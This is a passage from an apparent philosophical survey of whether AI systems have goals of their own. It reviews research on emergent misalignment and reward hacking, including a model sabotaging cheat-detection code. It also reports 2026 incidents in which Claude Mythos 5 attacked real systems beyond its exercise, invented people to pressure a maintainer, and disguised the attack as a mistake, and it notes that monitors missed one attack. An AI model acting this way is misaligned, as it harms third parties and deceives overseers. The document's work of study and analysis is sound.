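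A greater difficulty is that training may not determine which function a system has. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. The toad's visual system could have been selected to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. The philosopher Karen Neander favours the second answer, but the feeding success of the toad's ancestors is consistent with both.

The same ambiguity arises if the travel assistant learned from customers' ratings and the best-liked hotels were nearly all expensive. If the assistant's function is to find hotels that people like, booking an expensive hotel that nobody likes is a malfunction, and the assistant has the goal its developer intended but is bad at achieving it. If its function is to find expensive hotels, the same booking is a success, and the assistant has a goal that nobody intended. The training record is consistent with both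 functions because the two kinds of hotel were almost always the same.

This case is easier to judge with the prediction test. The auditor can offer the assistant cheap hotels that people love and expensive ones that they hate, and see which it books. She could therefore reasonably attribute the same booking to a goal under one test and to a fault under the other.

Selecting for a goal also doesn't determine whose goal it is. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd for them, but a sheepdog that rounds up children at a picnic does so only for itself.

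### Self-maintenance

A bacterium swimming towards sugar has a better claim to its goal than a thermostat has, although it is hardly more intelligent. The philosophers Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain why by setting three conditions for being an agent:

1. *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and thereby distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
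2. *Normativity*: things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to continue existing.
3. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself is the source of what it does.

The bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. Sugar keeps that chemistry going and poison destroys it, so sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, without anyone deciding this. It also changes course to reach the sugar. The third condition matters because a creature's needs can be met without any action on its part, as when a nurse looks after an unconscious patient.

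People want many things that have nothing to do with staying alive. Barandiaran and Almendros attribute these wants to a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a person's habits support one another and form an identity. Using themselves as an example, they say that a man who sees himself as a philosopher wants to write a good paper about ChatGPT, and writing it helps keep him a philosopher.

They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and largely fails the third. It depends on people and machines to keep it running, and the measure of error used to train it came from outside. It can often find a mistake in its own answer when asked, but they say it never does so unprompted. This last point is the weakest because, as they note, developers now build self-checking into "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

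GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, keeps no trace of what it has processed except the text it receives back as input. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. To turn such models into agents, developers have added longer memories, ways of planning, tools and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the system more of a source of its own behaviour. But the additions do not increase its individuality or normativity, so an agent could become far more capable without coming closer to a purpose of its own. They still allow machines goals in a weaker sense, using "goal" for both humans and machines but reserving "purpose" for humans and "end state" for machines.

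The Belgian cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar verdict by asking where values came from. He begins with autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. An organism dies if this process stops, so evolution favoured organisms that could recognise trouble in advance. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Over time more such mechanisms evolved, from taste and pain to fear, curiosity and a sense of fairness. In humans they make possible what Heylighen calls autotely, the ability to consciously choose one's goals according to one's own values.

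His argument about AI has three steps:

1. Values arise from a system's need to keep producing itself.
2. AI systems do not produce themselves or do anything to keep themselves going.
3. So AI systems have no values of their own, and their goals come from others.

Heylighen calls AI allotelic, meaning that it serves the ends of others. If the electricity failed at a data centre, he says, the model would stop, and the staff would have to restore the supply. He describes what AI has learned from human writing and ratings as "acquired preferences", not inherent values. Since people select AI systems for being useful, he expects them to be servile, not domineering. He also uses this account of values to argue against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

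Even if the first step is true of every value that has existed so far, it describes how values came about, not what it is to have one. Until the twentieth century, every chess player was alive too, yet nobody thinks that playing chess requires a metabolism. Heylighen can answer that a chess program has nothing at stake in the game, whereas a bacterium that fails to find sugar will die. The great advantage of the self-maintenance test is that it explains why a goal belongs to one thing and not to another, which the prediction test does badly. But the test assumes that only something with its own survival at stake can have a goal, and someone who thinks an AI agent could have its own goals would deny that.

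### Agents that act unprompted

Heylighen supports his view by claiming that models are active only while processing an input, do not learn from use because their weights (the numbers that store what they have learned) are frozen when training ends, and take their goals from users. All three claims fit chat models better than they fit the agents that companies were selling by the end of 2026.

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), they can browse the web, send emails and buy things on their own initiative, within the accounts the user has connected. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* gives two examples. A Dot can detect an alert about a software bug in the messaging app Slack and begin to investigate. Another Dot found that an early tester had not invoiced a publication, prepared the invoice,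 and submitted it once the tester approved.

Nobody typed a request about the invoice. Heylighen could say that some message or record still served as an input, and that nothing happens in the model between inputs. That may well be true, but it doesn't count against having a goal, since a night watchman who dozes until the alarm rings is still guarding the building. It matters more whether somebody has to start each action, and the Dot's user doesn't have to.

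The claim about learning also proves less than it seems to. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss it alongside the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that nobody has a belief unless they can change it in response to strong evidence. They reply that a model with frozen weights can still learn within a conversation. For example, GPT-3 tends to do better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's. Heylighen grants that a model's earlier exchanges with a user affect its later answers, but he sees those exchanges as a mere record of texts, which anyone could delete without leaving a trace.

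An AI agent that follows a project for weeks has to keep some record of it. Anyone who thinks that Otto's beliefs are partly in his notebook cannot dismiss that record just because it is outside the model. The extended mind thesis therefore makes a model and its stored notes look more like one lasting system, which could have goals that persist beyond any single conversation. This supports the opposite conclusion from that of defenders of inseparability, who use the thesis to argue that AI is part of us.

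Heylighen's third claim is the hardest to refute. The tester presumably wanted to be paid, and the Dot's intermediate goal of preparing an invoice served that purpose. Heylighen explicitly allows for such goals if they are subordinate to what the user wants. But developers also supply goals. Heylighen himself describes how they train models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a bomb, which works against the user who asks. More importantly, the claim is about where goals come from, and a goal that came from someone else can still be one's own, like the goal the doctors' daughter took from her parents.

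None of these claims covers another problem with Dots, which is that it's hard to say what would have the goal. Forlini reports that OpenAI sends a Dot's tasks to different models to save computing power. The user names and customises the Dot, but no single model is the Dot. Barandiaran and Almendros had already found it hard to say what the system was in the case of ChatGPT, since it might be the text being processed, the network that processes it or the hardware underneath. If a Dot pursues a goal for a month, the goal must belong to the whole arrangement of stored notes, permissions and whichever model is running. That could make sense, since a firm can keep its goals when its staff change. But the boundary between a Dot and OpenAI is much less clear than the boundary of a bacterium, which has a membrane.

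### Goals without feelings

Heylighen argues separately that to feel something is to experience it as good or bad for one's own life, so a system with no life to protect feels nothing. If a model writes that a question makes it anxious, its weights stay the same, and the next user will find no sign of anxiety. Fear, by contrast, changes a person's hormones, digestion and later behaviour. Heylighen doesn't think a robot body would be enough for feeling, because a robot is made of hard, inert parts that need only electricity.

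This is a plausible account of feelings, although Grzankowski and colleagues note that cognitive scientists still dispute whether consciousness requires a body. They recommend treating beliefs and desires separately from consciousness, because some plausible theories require much less for them. On a theory like Fodor's, a desire is just an internal state with the right content and the right effects. Human desires may involve much more, but Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a system with only this minimal kind would still have a real mental state. If so, an AI system could want something without having any feelings about whether it got it.

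In ordinary cases, too, self-maintenance and having goals of one's own don't seem to always go together. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low helps keep itself running, but that doesn't make a clean carpet its own goal. A defender of the test can fairly reply that the vacuum doesn't make or repair its own parts. It is harder to explain the case of a woman on hunger strike, who pursues a goal that is clearly her own by refusing to maintain her body.

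Barandiaran and Almendros hold that an identity made of habits can have norms that go beyond biological ones. On their account, the hunger striker is preserving who she is at the expense of her body. But if habits that sustain one another are enough to ground a goal, the test depends less on metabolism, and such habits may not require a living body. An AI agent whose stored rules and routines helped to keep one another in place might start to qualify. Nothing reported about Dots suggests that their rules and routines do this.

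Heylighen also allows that machines could have values of their own. He warns that if agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour those that spread best, and they could compete with people for electricity. He thinks allowing this would be unwise. So even on the test least favourable to AI, it lacks goals of its own because of how people currently build and use it, and that could change.

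### Reflective endorsement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires, and that a desire is more fully a person's own when he wants to be moved by it. He used cases like that of two men addicted to the same drug, one who hates his craving and one who is glad of it. Heylighen's autotely is close to Frankfurt's test, since it also involves conscious reflection on one's own values.

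If asked, a chat model will probably write that it stands by its commitment to being helpful. This is very weak evidence that it endorses the commitment. The model learned from people who wrote such things about themselves, and its developer may have rewarded such answers, so it would give the same answer whether or not anything inside it corresponded to an endorsement. Heylighen cites research suggesting that models make up plausible explanations of their own behaviour instead of reconstructing how it came about, and adds that people regularly do this too.

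Actions would be better evidence. A smoker who disowns his craving throws away his cigarettes and asks his friends not to offer him any. A travel assistant would do something similar if it reviewed its bookings, found that it favoured expensive hotels and, without anyone asking, added a rule to its stored notes to correct for this.

Constitutional AI, a training method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, already resembles reflection. The model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles that the developer chose, and the developer then trains it on the revised versions. A child also first learns to criticise herself by principles that her parents chose, but she can grow up to reject them, while constitutional AI has no stage at which the model could reject its principles.

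Endorsement is an imperfect test too, because someone else can produce it. Bob, whose AI system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, fully endorses what he now believes. A developer who can train an assistant to prefer expensive hotels can probably also train it to approve of that preference, and its approval would then give the auditor no new information. Frankfurt's critics have similarly asked why a person's desire about a desire should be any more their own than the desire it concerns. The test is also too strict for animals. A sheepdog that steals its owner's dinner is pursuing its own goal, since nobody else wanted it to have the dinner, but it has no opinion about whether it should want the dinner.

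### Four cases compared

The table applies the five tests to a thermostat, a chat model, a travel assistant and a person. The travel assistant keeps its own notes, acts unprompted, and still favours expensive hotels after its developer has told it to find the best value.

| Test | Thermostat | Chat model | Travel assistant | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Barely; "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts just as much | Within a conversation, often; across conversations, unsettled | Yes, if it finds expensive hotels by different routes | Yes |
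| Inner representation | Only the setting on the dial | It represents the world; whether it represents goals is unsettled | Unknown until somebody looks inside | Yes |
| Selected function | Its function comes from a designer, not from selection | Yes; predicting text and satisfying the people who rate it | Yes, but perhaps to find well-liked hotels, not expensive ones | Yes, through evolution and learning |
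| Self-maintenance | No | No | No, though it starts some of its own actions | Yes |
| Reflective endorsement | No | It can write that it endorses its goals, which is weak evidence | No, unless it corrects its own preferences | Yes for many goals, no for some cravings |

Only the person clearly passes all five tests, and only for some goals. The thermostat does badly on all of them, although it has a goal in the minimal sense. The tests give the most conflicting results for the travel assistant. Goldstein and Levinstein could say it has a goal if its behaviour were stable enough, but Barandiaran and Almendros would deny that it has a purpose, however stable its behaviour was.

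Under the prediction test, separateness is a matter of degree. In an invented example, an auditor asks an AI assistant to book hotels for 100 trips, each with a choice between one expensive hotel and one cheap one. She asks for luxury on 50 trips and the best value on the other 50. The assistant books the expensive hotel on all 50 luxury trips and on 35 of the others. Assuming that it does what she asks predicts 65 of the 100 bookings correctly, while assuming that it wants expensive hotels predicts 85.

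After retraining, the assistant books the expensive hotel on only 10 of the best-value trips. The assumption that it follows instructions now predicts 90 bookings, and the assumption that it wants expensive hotels predicts 60. The assistant's preference remains but explains much less. To rule out something like a stuck button, the auditor should also reorder the list and describe the hotels differently, since a system with a goal would still book the expensive ones. The preference for sponsored options that Maier and colleagues easily removed would score very low on this audit.

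Inner representation and endorsement also come in degrees. A state that tracks price might influence every booking or only close decisions, and people endorse some of their goals wholeheartedly and others with misgivings. With a selected function, it is usually hard to say which function a system has, rather than how much of one.

Self-maintenance comes closest to being an all-or-nothing test. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a system can be more or less the source of its own behaviour, but they require all three conditions, and they find no individuality in a language model. They could therefore accept every figure in the audit and still say that the auditor had measured how badly a tool was working. On that view, the assistant's preference may differ in content from what anyone wants and be hard for anyone to control, but it would be a goal that belongs to nobody.

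## Whether values learned from people can come apart from human values, 2012 to 2026

An AI assistant might keep booking expensive hotels after its developer has told it to stop, while still finding real hotels and getting the dates right. This assistant differs from people in one small preference, but Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent system could in principle differ from us in all its goals.

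Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. With some caveats, he holds that an artificial mind of almost any level of intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", such as counting the grains of sand on a beach. His argument comes down to three steps:

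1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. This skill helps a system reach a goal, whatever the goal is.
3. So a system could have the same skill and a different goal.

The caveats cover odd cases. A very simple system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system whose main goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise what is worth wanting and would therefore want it. Bostrom can answer that a system might plan very well without being motivated by moral truths. Critics complain that this answer depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. They have a point, but skill at planning would make a system with bad goals dangerous whether or not we call that skill intelligence.

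The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it would still be true if every AI system ever built had decent goals. Bostrom allows that a machine copied from a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives. Language models are not copies of anyone's brain, but they learn from what people have written, so it is reasonable to ask whether they inherit something similar.

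Human reproduction is the usual example of a goal departing from the process that produced it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and one result was a desire for sex. For most of history, acting on that desire tended to produce children, but contraception lets people satisfy it without having any. Biologists who understand what selection favoured use contraception too, so understanding the standard that shaped you doesn't make you adopt it.

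Training could similarly reward a model for pleasing people but leave it with some other aim that happened to please them at the time. The comparison with evolution has limits, because developers can inspect and retrain a model, whereas evolution doesn't foresee or correct anything. A model also learns directly from descriptions of what people want, and the most developed recent argument that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models is based on this second difference.

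### Filters of relevance

Heylighen, who denies that AI has inherent values, argues that language models could not be intelligent without absorbing human ones:

1. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible versions.
2. No physical system could evaluate all of them.
3. So an intelligent system needs learned filters that pick out a few relevant options.
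4. Language models learn their filters from human text, which reflects what people value.
5. So a language model's intelligence comes with human values built in.

Heylighen uses the term "frame problem" for the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to consider. He thinks the problem is worse outside games, where there is no limit to what could happen next. An AI system with the goal of removing every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. Replacing wood with metal would stop the termites, but the metal could rust.

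A language model avoids this by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. If asked to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong". Heylighen argues that, for the same reason, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing people have written would make that suggestion plausible, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example.

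The first three steps show that no system can find the best of all possible plans. But a system with a single harmful goal doesn't need the best plan. It could use rules of thumb and settle for one that works.

A system can also learn filters without human values. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It beat the rival program Stockfish while examining tens of thousands of positions a second to Stockfish's tens of millions, because it had learned which moves deserved attention. Its filters reflected what helped it win. Heylighen could fairly reply that a computer can simulate chess perfectly but not the world, so a system that has to deal with people needs to learn from them. That reply doesn't show that a system that learns human values would also have them.

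### What a swindler knows

A swindler who wants a widow's savings learns that she worries about her grandson's school fees, trusts people who go to her church and hates to seem rude. He ignores her garden because she doesn't care about it. Her values determine what he notices and says, but he doesn't share her aims, just as the burglar didn't share the aims of the family whose diaries he had read.

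Step 4 therefore shows only that a model needs to know what people value, which is a weaker claim than step 5. Heylighen can object that the swindler wants money for himself, while a model has no such motive because it doesn't need to maintain itself. If so, the reassurance comes from his argument about self-maintenance, and his argument about relevance adds little.

Heylighen also gives an example that counts against step 5. A user who is about to lose his job asks a model for help, and the model looks for damaging information to blackmail the boss with. Heylighen treats this as a real danger and recommends training models to refuse such steps. Blackmail passes the filter because a person in trouble might plausibly resort to it. He thinks published texts are unlikely to contain criminal plans, but crime novels and court reports contain many.

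His argument does give reason to think some goals are less likely. A model that has learned from people is unlikely to end up with the goal of counting sand. It could more easily pick up greed, spite or self-deception, which people have described at length.

### Values in conversation

The largest study of the values a model expresses in ordinary use is *Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They collected 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement rather than only facts. They then used a Claude model to identify the considerations that seemed to guide each answer, such as "historical accuracy" when a user asked about a disputed event.

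This produced a list of 3,307 values. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common, each appearing in nearly a quarter of the conversations. In 28.2 per cent of conversations Claude strongly supported the values the user expressed, and in 3 per cent it strongly resisted them. Values such as "dominance" and "amorality" appeared occasionally, and Huang's team thought most of these cases came from users who had tricked the model into ignoring its rules.

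The values Claude expressed were mostly ones that people approve of. In about a fifth of the conversations where it was supportive, Claude repeated the user's own values back. This is poor evidence of shared aims, because swindlers do it as well as good friends. The cases where Claude resisted users are better evidence that something besides the user's wishes guides it, although that could simply be the developer's rules. A study of conversations also cannot show what a model would do over many hours with nobody talking to it.

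Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues looked for values that models do not volunteer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they repeatedly made models choose between two outcomes from a list of 500. They then assigned each outcome an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing the first outcome over the second is

*P* = Φ[(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/√(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)],

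where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first outcome is worth half a unit more on average and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose it about 69 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also showed fewer of the circular preferences that Tversky found in people. Some of the models' preferences were not what any developer would have wanted. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and to value its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

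The ten-to-one figure is less reliable than it sounds. Mazeika's team calculated it from a fitted curve rather than by asking the model to trade ten lives for one. They estimated the value of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* log *N* + *b*, using natural logarithms, and then calculated what numbers of lives in different countries would have equal value. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference in *b*. With invented figures of 0.5 for *a* and 1.15 for *d*, the rate is about ten to one, but halving *d* reduces it to about three to one. Small errors in the fit can therefore change the rate substantially.

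Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that small changes in how options are presented can change the preferences models express. When they repeated the comparison of lives with a neutral answer allowed, GPT-4o mostly chose it. Forcing a choice may therefore have produced much of the apparent ranking. A weak preference can still matter when a system has to choose, such as when an assistant allocates scarce medicine, but this one is too sensitive to wording to count as a standing preference.

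### Bad code and bad character

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. The model's behaviour changed far more than they had expected. On eight selected questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

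In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed flawed code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model did not become hostile. The original model had evidently learned from the deception in its examples as well as from the code.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports had the same effect. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

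In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in such a model after the harmful training. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

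These results count against Heylighen's step 5. The models learned from human text, as he describes, yet a small amount of extra training brought out conduct that most people condemn. But the OpenAI results support part of his view, because the conduct seems to have come from the same human text. Betley's experiment deliberately used bad examples, so it doesn't show how often developers produce such a model by accident.

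### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its released products.

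The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which placed harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security firms that check new software. One firm's system leaked a password or similar credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to enter that firm's database. Throughout, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

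When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents in July, it largely accepted this explanation. It later concluded that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and those copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning showed clear recognition of such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

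The researchers also replayed the incident from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. It took the harmful actions in about 45 per cent of replays with or without these signs. Telling the model bluntly that it was connected to a live system on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

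Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that it was on the real internet, but usually carried on when Anthropic replayed the incident. Anthropic's researchers found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task.

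The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found another case in its own testing on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that after Mythos 5 failed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* adds that the model then passed this off as an innocent mistake, although under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should almost never lie. The attack failed and did no harm.

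AISI examined the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful, but it attacked just as often after the edit as before. It wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real.

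This is close to the swindler's combination of knowledge and indifference, because Mythos 5 could say what people would object to, but saying so did not change what it did. But someone's answer to a direct question does not always reveal their values. A driver who agrees that speeding kills may still speed when he is late, and we wouldn't conclude that he cares nothing for other people's lives. AISI warns that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish why it acted as it did.

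The two investigations also produced different results on how far giving Mythos 5 the facts can restrain it. In Anthropic's replays, a blunt statement of the facts stopped the original attack. In AISI's replays, edits saying that the target was a real person had no effect. The investigations covered different attacks and presented the information differently, so neither result shows how the model would react in general.

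In Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, which Kumari describes, Mythos 5 carried out an attack in 83 per cent of runs, while none of three other models did so in more than 13 per cent. In a simulation based on the earlier software-library incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

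In all these tests, the models had been instructed to attempt some form of cyberattack. In an earlier evaluation, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative, though AISI could not rule out that the models had noticed they were being tested. The incidents still led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk of misaligned models causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

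### Copied from people or produced by training

Such conduct has two main explanations. The first is that models copy it from human text. People have written a great deal about characters who lie, take revenge or talk themselves into things, and a model that can continue any text can continue these stories too. Anthropic describes a case outside its laboratory that fits this explanation well. A volunteer who maintained a software project rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind, much as people do on internet forums.

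The second explanation is that training on tasks produces the aim. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing a task, such as making a program pass its tests. If only completion is rewarded, the model may learn to put it ahead of everything else. The replays of the software-library incident provide some evidence for this. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to leave systems outside the exercise alone, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

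Anthropic searched its training records and found only partial support for this explanation, and no single cause. There were examples of biased reasoning in reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the tasks did not seem to reward such reasoning directly. Adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced it.

An earlier experiment suggests that both explanations can be true at once. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per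 cent of the time, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage.

The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. If rewards for cheating were enough to produce the sabotage, adding one sentence of permission should not have made such a difference. In human writing, people who break rules are often dishonest in other ways, but people who bend them with permission usually aren't. The training seems to have rewarded cheating, while what the model had learned from people determined whether it also took on a dishonest character.

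### Human in origin, opposed in content

Under both explanations, the resulting aims come from humans, but people don't necessarily share them. The clearest example is a model that has copied a human vice such as vengefulness. This is a human value in the sense that some humans have it, and an agent that learned it from them may be no stranger to us than a vengeful neighbour. But the agent still works against the target of its revenge. The claim that AI has human values can therefore mean either that it has values some people hold or that its values serve people's interests. Learning from human text makes the first more likely but doesn't ensure the second.

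Training can produce an aim that no person holds. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 programming tasks and rewards it whenever its program passes the tests. In 950 tasks, a program passes only if it does what the customer wants. In the other 50, the tests contain mistakes, so a good program fails and one written to exploit the mistakes passes. A model that aims to give customers what they want earns 950 rewards, and one that aims to pass the tests earns all 1,000. The training therefore favours the second aim, even though people wrote every task and test and none of them wanted programs that pass tests but don't work.

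The aims differ in only 5 per cent of the training tasks, so a developer who checked ten at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no difference. The difference may become much larger after release. If customers' tests are easier to fool than the developer's, a model that aims to pass tests will fool them more often, just as the desire for sex led to fewer children once contraception was available.

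Neither account requires the model to invent a goal from nothing, and the Mythos 5 incidents didn't either. The testers set the goal of finding the hidden information, so the model was pursuing it on their behalf, like the receptionist working on the firm's bid. But they had not asked it to rank that goal above avoiding harm to strangers. Given the effect of the reminders, this ranking may not have been stable enough to count as a value, but it was clearly opposed to what the testers wanted, since they didn't want to attack anybody real.

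Learning from people might at least make an AI system's misconduct easier to detect, because people have long experience of one another's excuses. But a humanlike excuse can also persuade, as it does among people. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the software-library attack. They would have missed it because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was a simulation.

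## Goals that belong to people and AI together, 2025 to 2026

Nobody who set up the 2026 security exercises wanted Claude Mythos 5 to attack real companies, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had a goal beyond its assigned task. The way people and an AI system work together can produce a result that the people never wanted. Some philosophers go further and believe that an organised group can have goals that none of its members has.

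They call this group agency. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends it with a short argument:

1. We cannot explain what some organised groups do unless we treat them as agents.
2. If we have to assume that a thing has some property in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property.
3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that some groups really are agents.

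Economists, for instance, explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit. This resembles Dennett's prediction test, but List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. He thinks an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and must be able to act on both. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent by this standard. Neither are workers on strike, because their individual aims already explain what they do together. A group agent doesn't need offspring, unlike the evolutionary individuals Rainey describes.

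### A plan that every member rejects

A result about voting that the philosophers List and Pettit published in 2002 makes it hard to argue that a firm's goals are just its members' goals under another name.

Suppose three directors of a travel firm are considering whether to replace the telephone staff with AI assistants. They agree that the firm should do so if, and only if, the plan would save money and be lawful.

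| | Saves money? | Lawful? | Go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority inconsistently accepts both conditions and rejects the plan that follows from them. List gives the same pattern of votes for three judges in a contract case.

The directors can escape the inconsistency in two ways, which Pettit compares in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. They can vote on the two conditions and let the decision follow, in which case the firm adopts a plan that only Ana supports. Or they can vote on the plan itself and reject it, but then the firm cannot justify its decision by the majority's views on money and the law. List and Pettit proved more generally that a group judging connected questions cannot always stay consistent if its view on each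 question depends only on its members' views on that question.

The gap widens with a third condition, that the plan must keep customers' data safe. Suppose also that an AI system with a vote has taken Carla's place. Ana now doubts only the safety, Ben only the legality and the AI system only the saving. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the firm goes ahead, although all three members reject the plan. If the firm then looks for another supplier when the first one fails, it has a goal by the definition used for thermostats and people, and neither the humans nor the AI system share it.

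Ana and Ben arguably authorised the result by agreeing to the voting procedure, but agreeing to abide by a vote doesn't make people want whatever wins. The example is sound, and it would work equally well with three humans. It also doesn't support the claim that human and AI goals are inseparable, because the firm's goal is an additional one. The members keep their own views, and the result depends on their disagreement.

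Researchers have begun to ask what happens when AI systems join such groups. The opening talk at the Institute for Ethics in AI's two-day conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), addressed whether a group of humans and AI could be blameworthy. The Institute also asked participants the more basic question of whether an AI system could be a member of a group agent at all.

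Most people who use an AI system don't form a group agent with it. The woman who went to Lisbon wanted a quiet room, and her assistant's developer wanted a commission. Those two goals are enough to explain the booking, so by List's standard there is no reason to add a third goal that belongs to the woman and her assistant as a pair.

### Alignment through institutions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect combined agents to become much more common. They predict that billions of people will work with hundreds of billions of AI agents in mixed teams they call "centaurs", and they reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it surpasses everyone. They cite corporations and states as precedents, because these already act in ways that no member fully controls. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand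 what the accounts did for the economy, and Evans and his co-authors regard the accounting system as more intelligent, in its function, than the scribe.

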